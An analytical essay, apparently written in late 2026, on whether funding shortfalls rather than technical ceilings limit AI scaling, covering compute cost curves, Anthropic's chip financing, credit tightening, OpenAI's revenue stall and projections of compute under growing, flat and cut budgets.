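# How AI risk changes if money, not technology, limits scaling

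## What it means for money to limit AI progress

Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) have improved their systems in large part by using more computing power, or compute, each year. This is called scaling. Compute can be measured in arithmetic operations, chips or dollars. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) states that the compute used for the most compute-intensive models has grown about fivefold a year. Growth at that rate is expensive, and developers may run short of money before they reach the limits of the technology. AI would then keep improving, but more slowly, and only some people could afford its strongest abilities.

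### Why each step costs a multiple of the last

Developers use training compute to create a model and inference compute to run it. During training, the developer feeds the model huge amounts of text and other data and adjusts its internal connections until it predicts that data well. This takes tens or hundreds of thousands of chips and lasts weeks or months. Developers pay for training once, but they pay for inference every time the model is used. Developers have also found that a model gives better answers if it works on a problem for longer, so they can now improve capability by spending more on inference as well as on training.

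For both kinds, each equal step in capability has tended to require multiplying the compute. Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), an essay by the philosopher Toby Ord, uses OpenAI's GPT models as an example. GPT-3 used about 70 times the training compute of GPT-2, and GPT-4 about 70 times that of GPT-3. Users could see the improvement each time, but in most fields people would expect a visible improvement from 70 times the resources.

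The pattern comes from scaling laws, which are measured relationships between compute and a model's error. A simple form is L = A × C^(−α), where L is the part of the error that training can still remove, C is compute, A is a constant and α is a small number. Halving L takes 2^(1/α) times the compute. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) puts that factor at roughly 90, which corresponds to an α of about 0.15. Ord's essay gives a factor of a million because it uses an older curve that OpenAI fitted to a model's total error, not just the removable part. Either way, costs rise steeply as error falls. These laws are also only empirical, and Bengio and colleagues warn that they may break down at untried scales.

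Progress has still been fast because chips and algorithms improve while spending grows. Better chips raise price-performance, the amount of compute a dollar buys, and better algorithms achieve the same capability with less compute. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) estimates that each year price-performance rises about 1.5-fold, investment in hardware about 2.5-fold and algorithmic efficiency about threefold, which together multiply to roughly elevenfold. A shortage of money directly slows only the growth in investment. Price-performance and algorithmic efficiency can keep improving, although they may also slow if researchers have less compute for experiments.

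### Three limits

Scaling can stop for different reasons. A technical ceiling is the point where more compute no longer improves AI. An economic limit is the point where more compute would still improve AI but nobody will pay for it. A supply limit is a shortage of chips, electricity or building capacity that more spending cannot quickly fix.

Suppose someone wants to use AI to break into a well-defended bank's payment system, and the job would take $1 million of inference compute if AI can do it at all. Under a technical ceiling, no AI can do it even with $1 billion of compute, so the bank is safe from this attack even if the attacker is an intelligence agency. Under an economic limit, AI can do it for anyone who pays. A teenager can't afford it and most criminals wouldn't risk the money, but an intelligence agency could pay, and so could a gang that expects to steal $20 million. Under a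 supply limit, the AI is good enough and the agency has the money, but other customers have already booked the chips, so the agency has to wait or outbid one of them.

A single task may be worth doing even at a very high cost. *Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series*, a post on the forum LessWrong, raises the possibility that a $100,000 query could solve an open research problem where a $100 query gets nowhere, but leaves open whether the world works like that. In some cases it now does. Genewein and colleagues list several results that AI has reached only with heavy spending on compute, including a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow.

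The bank example assumes that the model already exists. The cost of training can also prevent a stronger model from being built. In that case nobody, rich or poor, has the model until a company or government decides to pay to train it.

*A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs* (Hao and Merrill, 2026) models a firm that trains one large language model and sells its output to customers, each of whom will buy only above some minimum quality. A bigger model trained on more data is always better and so attracts more customers, but the cost of training grows with the square of the model's size, while quality grows much more slowly than size. Profit therefore peaks at some finite size, and a firm that wants to maximize profit stops there even though it knows a larger model would be better.

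That stopping point can move as chips and methods improve. In the version of their economic model where willingness to pay rises with the logarithm of quality, Hao and Merrill find that recent gains in both would let the most profitable training budget grow by up to about fourfold a year. With no further gains in chips, the figure is threefold. If training data run short, cheaper chips instead lower the budget, because the firm has no more data to train on and so trains the same AI model for less money. The economic model assumes a single firm without rivals, which is a big assumption for this industry, since companies in a race may spend well past the point of greatest profit.

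### How the limits mix

In practice the three are hard to distinguish, partly because more capable AI brings in more money. OpenAI describes a revenue loop in which better AI earns more, the earnings buy more compute, and the compute makes better AI. OpenAI's *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* adds that the company's revenue "directly tracks available compute". If so, a technical ceiling would first be visible in the company's financial accounts. Models would stop improving, sales would flatten, and investors would leave, which an observer could easily mistake for an economic limit.

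In Tremlett and Ord's *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (2026), Ord doubts that OpenAI's growth in compute caused its matching growth in revenue. OpenAI's figures show both roughly tripling each year, which implies that revenue rises in exact proportion to compute. Ord finds this hard to believe because revenue depends on competitors, prices and whether any new customers are left. He thinks it more likely that revenue determines how much compute the company can afford. This is a good argument against the claim that ten times the compute would have brought ten times the sales. It does not show that capability has little effect on revenue, and Ord's own earlier essay allows that financial returns may grow much faster than technical scores. The direction of causation matters for forecasting because, if Ord is right, a price war or a shortage of new customers could slow AI progress without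 any technical problem.

A shortage of chips can become a shortage of money because it raises prices. In September 2026 the cloud company Nebius announced that it would raise its hourly rates for four kinds of Nvidia chip by 17 to 21 per cent, as Scott (2026) reported in *Nebius (NASDAQ: NBIS) Hikes AI Compute Prices By Up To 21%*. If a small laboratory drops a project after such a rise, it has run out of money because supply is limited. Scarcity can also ease fast. Later in the year, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden surplus. If the largest buyers cut their budgets, the chips they give up become cheaper for everyone else, so an economic limit on the leaders may ease the economic limit on smaller users.

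### The bottleneck in two reports of 2026

Bengio and colleagues treat the economic limit as one of several things that could slow progress before 2030. They estimate that the compute for a leading training run costs about $500 million and expect the next generation to cost between $1 billion and $10 billion. When they wrote, consumers' trust in AI was low on average and many companies were struggling to use it, so investing hundreds of billions of dollars was "a bet on uncertain returns". If the revenue does not come, companies may cut spending sharply. The fivefold yearly growth in training compute would then slow, and further gains would depend more on algorithmic progress. They call this a potential ceiling on capability, but it is not a technical ceiling in the sense above, because in their account more compute would still help.

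They also judge that chips and electricity will probably not stop the growth before 2030 if investment holds up. They name uncertainty about investment as a major reason why AI's abilities in the coming years are hard to predict. Their evidence ends in late 2025, so newer revenue figures carry more weight than their account of weak adoption.

Genewein and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, look further ahead, to the transition from artificial general intelligence (AGI, AI at about human level) to artificial superintelligence (ASI, AI more capable than large organisations of people). They write that scaling may need more investment, chips, energy and raw materials than the world can keep supplying, though rising returns from AI in use, efficiency gains and new infrastructure could ease this bottleneck. They argue that cost may become a major bottleneck if AI advances only through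 scaling, but may be a minor obstacle if AI advances through better methods or by improving itself. They leave how much cost will matter as an open research question.

Their list puts money and materials under one heading, but the distinction is useful for work on risk because a shortage of money can end sooner. A government can find a few billion dollars in one budget, whereas Bengio and colleagues estimate that a new chip factory takes three to five years to build.

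### Is an economic limit only diminishing returns?

A sceptic could argue that the economic limit is just the technical limit described in financial terms. On this view, diminishing returns to compute make each new model a smaller improvement on the last, so customers will not pay much more for it and spending stops.

Two analyses support the objection. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, worked from earlier models and found that raising the compute budget from $10 million to $100 million lifted the share of AI-written programs that passed their tests from about 65 to about 75 per cent. A billion dollars would raise it to 80 per cent, and a trillion to only 90. *The AI Scaling Wall of Diminishing Returns* (2025) fits a curve to scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad exam for AI models, and finds that at the top end each tenfold increase in compute adds one or two percentage points.

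The steep cost curve is a technical fact, as the sceptic says, and money would run short much later without it. But where spending stops also depends on what the AI is used for. Exam scores have to flatten, since nobody can get more than 100 per cent, but other measures can keep rising. Fogelson and colleagues imagine two engineers who use the same AI to write code. One checks its work every few hours and wants fewer mistakes between checks, so she will notice less and less difference between an expensive model and a cheap one. The other wants to hand over longer and longer tasks, and for him the expensive model stays ahead. Technical gains can also fail to sell. OpenAI withdrew its model GPT-4.5 although, as Bengio and colleagues note, it had improved about as much as the scaling laws predicted.

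If money is the limit, three things also follow that don't follow from diminishing returns alone. First, the limit can ease as prices fall. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the compute cost of a fixed AI task drops at least fourfold a year, and at that rate the $1 million break-in would cost about $1,000 after five years. Second, a rich buyer can pay now, so a capability that is missing from the market may still exist inside a government or a large company. Third, funding can return suddenly, after one profitable product or one military scare, whereas a technical limit lifts only when somebody finds a better method. OpenAI's *Building abundant intelligence* describes a milder version of this process, in which more work becomes worth giving to AI as it gets cheaper, and the revenue pays for the next round of investment.

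At the extreme, the sceptic is right that it makes little practical difference whether money or technology limits progress. If each clear step takes 70 times the compute of the last, the step after a $500 million training run would cost $35 billion at today's prices, which the largest companies could afford. The step after that would cost about $2.5 trillion, which no company could pay unless prices fell a long way.

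### From the limit to the risk

A risk scenario describes how AI development might lead to serious harm, usually with dates and enough detail for a reader to dispute particular steps. It contains one or more threat models, which specify who or what would do the harm, how, and with what resources. If money limits AI progress, those resources must include a budget. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it, and the word also refers to the speed of this change. Governance leverage is the influence that a government or other rule-maker gains by controlling something developers need, such as advanced chips.

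Revising a scenario for an economic limit works best in a fixed order, because each step needs the result of the one before. The first step is to check that money is the binding limit, rather than chips or the technology itself. The second is to project how much compute the money will buy if budgets keep growing, stay level or fall. The third is to convert that compute into capability, as *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) tries to do for the length of task that an AI can complete. The fourth is to estimate what one use of that capability costs and how soon the cost will fall, since those are what matter for misuse. The last is to use these results to revise the speed of takeoff, the threat models and the choice of rules.

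## Checking whether money is the binding limit

A limit is binding if easing it alone would lead developers to use more compute and get better AI from it. Suppose a developer receives an extra $10 billion. If the developer can use it to buy working chips this year and train a better model on them, money was the limit. If every chip already has a buyer, the extra money mostly drives up prices, and the limit is supply. If the developer gets the chips but the next model is no better, the limit is technical. Nobody can run this experiment on a whole industry, so analysts have to infer the result from interest rates, chip prices, delivery dates and test scores.

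### What each limit looks like

A shortage of money appears first where companies raise it. Funding rounds fail, close late, or bring in less than the company asked for. Credit spreads widen, meaning lenders charge companies a larger premium over the interest rate on safe government bonds. The shortage reaches the chip market later, when developers postpone orders, some chips sit idle, and the hourly rent for a chip falls.

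A supply limit has nearly the opposite effects. Rents rise, chips and buildings arrive late, and companies have money they want to spend but can't. If the limit is technical, test scores hardly improve even when several developers train models with much more compute. One developer's results aren't enough, because it may have botched a training run. The test must also be hard enough that scores could still rise.

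Interest rates rise when lenders get nervous, but also when borrowers suddenly want much more money, so it helps to check the amount lent as well as the rate. If rates rise and lending falls, lenders have pulled back, whereas if both rise, demand for loans has grown. The same check works for chips. Lower rental prices suggest that supply has caught up if orders are growing, or that buyers have run short of money or interest if machines are going unsold.

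The order of events helps distinguish a technical ceiling from a shortage of money. At a technical ceiling, test scores flatten before funding runs out, whereas when money is the limit, funding tightens while larger models are still improving.

Money can also be the binding limit for some kinds of company and not others. Hyperscalers, the giant technology companies such as Amazon and Google, can pay for data centres out of profits from other businesses. Developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic rely much more on investors. Neoclouds, younger companies that rent out AI chips, rely heavily on loans, so a shortage of credit is likely to affect them first.

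### How Anthropic financed its chips

In November 2025 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, announced a plan to invest $50 billion in computing infrastructure in the United States. Its annualized revenue, meaning recent sales scaled up to a full year, was then below $9 billion. Outside investors have since lent nearly $50 billion for the project, according to the research group Epoch AI. Its *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces this lending in detail and is the best public test of whether investors will lend to an AI developer based on expected growth.

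Most of the debt, $34.5 billion, pays for chips. Funds managed by the investment firm Apollo, together with Blackstone and several global banks, led the lending to AI XPV Platform, a company that exists only for this deal. The company buys more than a gigawatt's worth of Google's AI chips (TPUs) and leases them to Anthropic for five years, using the lease payments to repay the lenders. If Anthropic defaults, Broadcom, a supplier that profits when customers install more TPUs, can take over the lease or arrange a sale of the machines. It must then cover any losses the protected lenders still have, up to a reported $29 billion.

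The lenders fall into groups, or tranches, with different rights:

| Tranche | Amount | Interest | Broadcom's guarantee | Order of repayment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | $6 billion | 1 percentage point above US Treasury yields | Yes | Before B |
| A2 | $24 billion | 5.75% | Yes | Before B |
| B | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | No | Last |

The B lenders rely on Anthropic's payments and the resale value of the machines. Their willingness to lend at 8.5 per cent is evidence that private investors will take a risk on an AI developer, but they supplied only 13 per cent of the money. The deal does not show whether investors would have lent the other $30 billion without Broadcom, either at that rate or at a higher one.

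The gap of 2.75 percentage points between the interest rates on A2 and B is the most that Broadcom's promise could be worth to a lender. Part of the gap may exist because, as Epoch AI points out, the A2 lenders are also repaid first. On $24 billion, the gap comes to $660 million a year in interest.

A second set of loans, totalling about $15.2 billion, pays for data centre buildings at five sites with a combined capacity of 1.43 gigawatts. The borrowers will rent the buildings to a firm called Fluidstack, which will supply the space to Anthropic. Google has agreed to absorb part of the lenders' losses if Fluidstack stops paying. Even so, the $3.2 billion loan for one site, Lake Mariner, has an interest rate of 7.75 per cent. Epoch AI takes this as a sign that lenders still see meaningful risks, such as construction delays and the conditions attached to Google's support.

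Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on compute for leading developers. The companies behind the chip deal want to repeat it to finance more than 20 gigawatts by the end of 2028. At the first deal's price, the chips alone would cost close to $700 billion. Investors have so far agreed to finance about a twentieth of that.

### Lenders pulled back in the autumn

Credit has tightened considerably since Epoch AI published its analysis on 12 August. Global issuance of AI debt fell from $113 billion in June to $23 billion in September, according to figures published in October by Parekh (2026) in *AI*. A single deal can be worth $35 billion, so a fall in monthly issuance is weak evidence on its own, but borrowing also became more expensive. The yield on the safest data-centre bonds rose from below 5 per cent in January to nearly 7 per cent in November, according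 to Blakeley (2026) in *The AI boom is running out of credit*, a critical newsletter article. On a $10 billion data centre, two extra percentage points cost $200 million a year. Analysts at investment banks warn that companies will find it much harder to issue these bonds once yields approach 8 per cent.

Higher prices combined with less lending suggest that lenders pulled back. In mid-October, Mills (2026) reported in *The debt-fueled AI boom is cracking* that banks were retreating. By early November, Ma (2026) was asking in *The AI boom is facing another supply crunch* whether there is enough capital for everyone's plans.

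Part of the difficulty is that banks don't want to keep all these loans. They prefer to pass the risk on to insurers and other investors, and a bank that can't do so has less room for the next loan. By late October, bankers were finding it harder to pass the risk on, according to *AI债务融资激增 华尔街信贷市场开始担忧吃不消* (2026), an article on the Chinese financial site 金融界. The article also describes double-digit yields on some AI infrastructure debt and a jump in the cost of insuring against default by Broadcom, Oracle and SpaceX, to levels more typical of risky borrowers. It relays a warning from the trading firm Citadel Securities about the trillions that technology giants still plan to borrow. Citadel Securities did not predict a credit crunch, and the technology giants raised tens of billions of dollars that same week.

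The rise for Broadcom matters most for the Anthropic deal, because a guarantee is worth only as much as the guarantor's ability to pay. If investors trust Broadcom less, its guarantee will lower the interest on the next deal by less. Reuters' *Banks, investors grow wary of AI debt, spooked by market selloff* (2026) reported on 9 November that some banks had told market participants they would be reluctant to finance more AI deals, even with guarantees from the best-known technology companies. The same banks had been eager to lend a few weeks earlier. The change followed a fall in share prices that took $2.5 trillion off the Nasdaq 100 in one day, so it may partly reverse if the market recovers.

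### OpenAI's revenue stall

OpenAI's recent figures look like a clear example of an economic limit. At the end of November its annualized revenue was roughly $50 billion, about the same as two months before and about 20 per cent below its internal target, according to *Wall Street Journal* figures cited in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026). *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026) reports that revenue had risen 50 per cent between the second and third quarters, followed by an operating loss of $13.5 billion in the latest quarter.

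Investors have become more cautious too. In September, OpenAI sought $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion. It later cut the target to at most $20 billion, at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, and had secured about $11 billion by early December. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Struggles to Close $20 Billion Funding Round as Investors Balk*, relays these figures from the *Financial Times*, along with one adviser's remark that no wealthy client had shown interest.

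OpenAI is not about to run out of money, though. It expects to burn $45 billion in cash this year, and a person familiar with its finances told Forlini that it has $130 billion on its balance sheet. If it can spend all of that, the money would last almost three years at the present rate, or until early 2028 if the burn doubled every year. But OpenAI may still have to increase its compute more slowly than it would like.

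It is less clear that OpenAI's trouble reflects a limit on the whole industry. The *Journal*'s sources partly blame that trouble on the poor reception of OpenAI's latest model, GPT-6.2. Google's newest model was selling well at the same time, and Anthropic has won many of the business customers OpenAI wants. Money that goes to a rival instead of OpenAI still pays for AI compute.

In November, equity investors were willing to fund a leading AI developer while banks were turning AI borrowers away. Anthropic raised $81 billion when it listed on the stock market that month, according to *OpenAI Is Hitting Serious Financial Trouble* (Landymore, 2026), and one investor in both Anthropic and OpenAI called OpenAI the biggest loser from the listing. Anthropic had to accept a valuation of $1.5 trillion instead of the $2 trillion first expected, but by 4 December its shares were 45 per cent above the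 offer price.

### Revenue and spending across the industry

The combined revenue of the two leading developers is a better measure of demand, because customers who switch from one to the other cancel out. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) finds that the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic tripled in 2024, more than quadrupled in 2025, and then rose from $30 billion to $105 billion in roughly the first eight months of 2026. It also identifies a possible slowdown during 2026, as the total nearly doubled in the first quarter, to about $55 billion, and then took around four months to double again.

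Their count ends before OpenAI's stall, but analysts can use it to test whether growth has slowed since. If the combined total had kept doubling every four months, it would have reached about $210 billion by December. With OpenAI at $50 billion, Anthropic would need about $160 billion, up from $65 billion at the end of July. Anything much lower would mean the pair's growth has slowed. Anthropic is now a listed company and has to publish quarterly accounts, which will help to settle this.

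The two companies count sales differently, so the sum is less exact than it looks. Suppose a customer pays $100 for AI through a cloud provider that keeps $20. Anthropic records $100 of revenue and lists the provider's $20 as an expense, while OpenAI, on certain partner sales, records only $80. In September the press widely reported annualized revenue of $70 billion for OpenAI, and in October the figure became $50 billion. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, explains that OpenAI hadn't lost $20 billion of sales; the higher number was an attempt to apply Anthropic's method for investors who wanted a fair comparison. The difference in methods affects growth rates less than totals, as long as each company sticks to one method and the share of its sales that goes through cloud providers stays about the same.

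The hyperscalers are still increasing their spending. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta spent over $210 billion on capital expenditure (capex), here mostly data centres and chips, in the third quarter of 2026. That was 84 per cent more than a year earlier, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). The four companies expect to spend $720 billion to $740 billion over the whole year, which they will reach if fourth-quarter spending roughly matches the third. They have told investors that spending will rise again in 2027, and Fitzgerald thinks their combined total is likely to reach a trillion dollars.

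However, the four companies' combined free cash flow, which is the cash they bring in minus their capex, is shrinking quickly. It was $209 billion in the year to September 2025, about $151 billion in the year to June 2026 and $62 billion in the year to September 2026. Another fall as large as the last would take it below zero. Amazon, Google and Meta already had negative free cash flow in the third quarter. A company can carry on like this by borrowing or using its savings, and Amazon's chief executive told investors "We can fund this plan." But the hyperscalers are becoming less able to ignore nervous lenders with each quarter.

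### Chips, deliveries and test scores

Nebius's price rise in September suggested that supply was the limit. The surplus The Information described later in the autumn suggests a shortage of money, and the falling rents are better evidence of that than the unsold servers. Servers may go unsold because buyers lack buildings with enough electricity, which would be a supply limit. But a shortage of buildings should raise rents for chips that are already running. If those rents fall too, customers are probably short of money or want less compute.

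Supply still matters. In October, Microsoft made a small cut to its planned capex for 2026, lowering it by $5 billion, or about 3 per cent, and citing late deliveries of capacity by outside companies. An analyst who saw only the lower number might have mistaken the cut for financial caution.

There is little sign of a technical ceiling. Test scores kept rising in 2026, and You and Bye write that progress "looks steady" and expect it to continue for at least a few years. The disappointment over GPT-6.2 is weak evidence of a ceiling. One early tester who hated some aspects of the model was very impressed by how well it operated a computer, and a ceiling would have affected Google and Anthropic too. AI also reached mathematical results this year through heavy spending on compute, which would be hard to explain if extra compute had stopped helping.

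### Is financing binding yet?

Epoch AI makes a good case that financing was not the limit in the first half of 2026. Investors lent more than five times Anthropic's annualized revenue, and they lent much of it before that revenue rose sharply, reaching $47 billion by May. Epoch AI also expects each successful deal to make the next one easier, because lenders can see a record of payments.

The opposing view is that this financing depends on a few customers and guarantors, so governments might also be able to exert influence through them. Anthropic's payments support both the chip debt and, through Fluidstack, the data-centre debt. Broadcom and Google back those payments, and both earn more when Anthropic installs more TPUs. If Anthropic stopped paying, the likely cause would be a slump in demand for AI. In a slump, the used chips would sell for little and Broadcom's own sales would suffer,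 so the lenders could lose several of their protections at once. Broadcom and Google have other businesses and long records of paying their debts, so they could probably still pay for one failed customer, but it is much less certain that they could support 20 gigawatts of similar deals.

For new projects, the evidence since August favours the more worried view, because some banks are turning down guaranteed loans, the arrangement that Epoch AI relied on. For compute already on order, Epoch AI's conclusion still holds. The chip lenders pay out their $34.5 billion in about 16 stages and expect to have paid out around $24 billion by summer 2027. Anthropic's compute can therefore keep growing for a while even if nobody signs another deal. Tighter lending this autumn would mostly reduce the compute that comes into use from late 2027.

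As of December 2026, money seems to have already limited many neoclouds and other weaker borrowers and to have started constraining OpenAI. It does not yet limit Anthropic or the hyperscalers, although the hyperscalers increasingly need to borrow. Late deliveries still hold up some projects.

### Mistakes that distort the diagnosis

One company's bad quarter may not reflect the state of the industry. On 4 December, after the news about OpenAI's revenue, shares in the neocloud CoreWeave fell 12 per cent and shares in the chip designer Nvidia fell 8 per cent. But Nvidia's chief executive had faced a difficult Senate hearing the day before, so the fall in its shares is a poor measure of what investors concluded about AI demand. A successful company's access to credit may not be typical either. Anthropic was the fastest-growing large company in the industry when it borrowed its $50 billion, and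 a developer with flat sales might not get the same terms.

Another mistake is to count commitments as spending. Google had $924 billion of future purchase commitments at the end of September, but its capex for the quarter was $51 billion. At that pace the commitments would take four and a half years to fulfil, and they include energy and inventory as well as data centres. A commitment shows what a company planned when it signed the contract. If revenue disappoints, the company may renegotiate or have to pay for capacity it no longer wants. Capex can also leave out data centres that a company rents. Meta owns only 20 per cent of two data-centre projects expected to cost $41 billion, and it will pay rent for them from 2028 and 2029, so most of the construction cost may never appear in its capex.

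Deals between suppliers and customers make it easy to count the same money several times. The Anthropic chip deal could appear in the news as $34.5 billion of new debt, about $34.5 billion of sales for the chip suppliers, at least $34.5 billion of lease payments promised by Anthropic, and a $29 billion commitment by Broadcom. Adding these up would give more than $130 billion for about $35 billion worth of machines. Similarly, if a supplier invests $10 billion in a developer and the developer spends it on the supplier's chips, the developer reports a successful funding round and the supplier reports strong sales, but no outsider has put in any money. An analyst can avoid both problems by counting the machines once and then identifying who outside the deal is paying for them, either customers who use the AI or lenders who have no chips to sell.

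The table gives the readings for early December 2026.

| Indicator | Current reading | What it suggests | What would change the diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funding rounds | OpenAI cut its target from $30 billion to $20 billion; Anthropic raised $81 billion | Money is short for one leading developer | A second leading developer fails to raise what it needs, or OpenAI fills its round easily |
| Yields on the safest data-centre bonds | Near 7%, up from below 5% in January | Money is getting tighter | Yields above 8% would mean a severe shortage; a return towards 5% would end the scare |
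| New AI debt | $23 billion in September, down from $113 billion in June | Lenders have pulled back | Several months of higher issuance at stable or lower yields |
| Guaranteed loans | Some banks are reluctant to make them | The method that financed Anthropic is under strain | Another deal of about $35 billion on similar terms |
| Revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $105 billion combined in August; OpenAI flat since about the end of September | Strong demand, possibly slowing | Combined revenue stays flat for two quarters |
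| Hyperscaler capex | Over $210 billion in the third quarter; increases planned for 2027 | Money does not limit these companies yet | One of them cuts its 2027 plan and gives cost or funding as the reason |
| Hyperscaler free cash flow | $62 billion over 12 months, down 59% in a quarter | They will depend more on lenders | It turns negative while their borrowing costs rise |
| Chip rents | Rose in September, fell later in the autumn | A move from a supply limit towards a money limit | Rents rise again for several months |
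| Deliveries | Late capacity cost Microsoft $5 billion of planned capex | Supply still holds up some projects | Long delays at several hyperscalers at once |
| Test scores | Still rising | No technical ceiling | Several developers use far more compute and their scores stay flat on tests with room to improve |

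## Projecting how much computing power the money will buy

When a developer's budget stops growing, its compute can still grow, because each new generation of chips does more work per dollar. A projection therefore has to combine the budget with price-performance:

growth in compute = growth in spending × growth in price-performance

If a developer spends twice as much as last year and each dollar buys 1.3 times as much compute, the developer gets 2.6 times as much compute. The 1.3 comes from Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), which estimates that AI chips have historically become about 30 per cent more cost-effective each year.

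OpenAI's growth roughly fits the formula. Its president, Greg Brockman, testified to a 2026 compute budget of $50 billion, three times the 2025 figure. Under the formula, that implies 3.9 times the compute, close to the fourfold growth that Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates for both 2024 and 2025.

### Three budgets for one developer

Suppose a developer rents $50 billion of compute a year. On the growth path, its compute quadruples every year and its budget rises to cover the cost. On the flat path, it keeps spending $50 billion a year. On the cut path, its budget halves to $25 billion in the first year and stays there. The table gives yearly spending, followed by compute as a multiple of today's.

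| Path | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth | $154 billion; 4 | $473 billion; 16 | $1,457 billion; 64 |
| Flat | $50 billion; 1.3 | $50 billion; 1.7 | $50 billion; 2.2 |
| Cut | $25 billion; 0.65 | $25 billion; 0.85 | $25 billion; 1.1 |

On the growth path, spending has to rise about 3.1-fold a year (4 divided by 1.3). By the third year the developer pays roughly $1.5 trillion, about twice what the four largest hyperscalers together plan to invest in 2026. The leading developers have roughly kept to this path so far. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, OpenAI's compute spending is growing threefold a year and Anthropic's fourfold. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in all of 2023 and close to $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

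On the flat path, the developer needs more than five years to quadruple its compute and about 16 years to reach the 64-fold increase it would reach in three years on the growth path. On the cut path, it loses a third of its compute at once and takes a little over two and a half years to recover its starting level.

These multiples apply to all of a developer's compute, not just the part it uses to build new models. In 2025 OpenAI split its compute about evenly between inference and research and training combined. A developer on the flat path could raise the research and training share from half to three quarters, which would give that work 1.95 times as much compute after a year instead of 1.3 times. But that would leave about a third less compute than at the start of the year for inference, which customers pay for.

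The results also depend heavily on the price-performance figure. Epoch AI's newer estimate, based on chips sold from 2023 to 2025, is an improvement of 49 per cent a year, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 36 to 66 per cent. At 49 per cent, the growth path costs about $970 billion in the third year, the flat path gives 3.3 times today's compute and the cut path gives 1.7 times. Price-performance improved by only about 6 per cent a year until mid-2024, though, and then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

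That estimate uses purchase prices, and rental prices can move the other way. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that the hourly price of an Nvidia H100 chip on a one-year contract rose from $1.70 in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. A developer with a fixed budget could rent 28 per cent fewer of these chips in March than in October. So 1.3 is a reasonable long-run average for a renter, but it may be badly wrong for any single year.

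An industry-wide spending freeze would change price-performance too. Chip rents would probably fall at first, and chip designers such as Nvidia might have to accept lower profit margins, so each dollar would buy more computing power. Later improvement could slow because chip designers pay for research out of sales. The figure for this scenario might therefore be well above 1.3 in the first year and lower afterwards.

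Some projections extrapolate only the money and ignore price-performance. Heninger (2025), in *Trends in Economic Inputs to AI*, found that the capital raised by OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was growing between 2.2-fold and 3.5-fold a year. If that continued, leading AI companies could exhaust US venture capital by mid-2027 and all the world's wealth by 2033. Heninger called the extrapolation reckless and used it only to ask whether the trend could last. Compute could keep growing after those dates, because it rises by 30 per cent a year even on a flat budget. Ignoring price-performance can also make growth look too expensive. Assuming that fourfold compute needs fourfold spending would put the growth path's third-year cost at $3.2 trillion, more than double the correct figure.

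### Why owners fare better than renters

The three paths assume that the developer rents its chips and renews its contracts every year at current prices, so its compute depends only on that year's budget. An owner can also use chips it bought in earlier years and hasn't yet scrapped, so it does much better when spending stops growing. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their chips, while Google and Meta own very large numbers of them.

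Suppose an owner has bought four times as much compute each year as the year before, and its chips last five years. If it now freezes its spending on chips, its total compute nearly doubles in the first year and reaches 4.8 times today's level after three years, while the renter's reaches 2.2 times with the same freeze. If both halve their spending instead, the owner's compute grows by about half in the first year, while the renter's falls by a third. The owner's advantage is temporary, because after five years of flat spending its compute also grows by only 30 per cent a year.

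Owners also pay most of their costs in advance. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, a typical one-gigawatt data centre costs $38 billion up front and only $0.9 billion a year to operate. A renter pays far more each year. OpenAI reportedly spent $16 billion on cloud compute in 2025, when it had an average of about 1.25 gigawatts, or roughly $13 billion per gigawatt. An owner short of money can therefore keep its machines running for a fraction of what a renter would need, but one with large debts may have to sell the chips to repay its lenders.

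A long lease, such as Anthropic's five-year lease of Google's chips, falls in between. The developer keeps the same machines at the same price, so it can't easily cut its spending and doesn't benefit from cheaper chips until the lease ends. If a developer had followed the growth path using only five-year leases and then froze its budget, less than 1 per cent of its leases by value would expire in the next year. Its compute would hardly grow, instead of rising by 30 per cent.

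The world's installed stock of AI computing power can grow substantially even in a year when spending on chips falls sharply. Epoch AI estimates that chip makers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025, triple the total a year earlier, which implies that buyers added about 13 million that year. If they had spent the same amount again in 2026, they would have added about 17 million more, and the stock would have grown by 87 per cent. Even if they had halved their spending, it would have grown by 43 per cent.

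### How long leading developers can outgrow everyone else

A developer on the growth path also has to find enough chips. In May 2026 Epoch AI argued that leading developers can increase their compute faster than the world's stock grows only while other users still hold a large share of that stock. OpenAI had perhaps 10 to 15 per cent of the AI compute in operation at the end of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15 to 20 per cent, and the five developers with the most compute probably had less than half. Much of the rest runs smaller companies' models, image generators and the systems that choose what people see on social media.

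Epoch AI uses "headroom" to mean the share of the world's AI compute that the leading companies don't yet hold. Suppose OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20 per cent of that compute, and their compute quadruples each year while the world's total triples. Their share then grows by a third each year, reaching 27, 36, 47, 63 and 84 per cent over five years. After that, their compute can grow little faster than the world's total.

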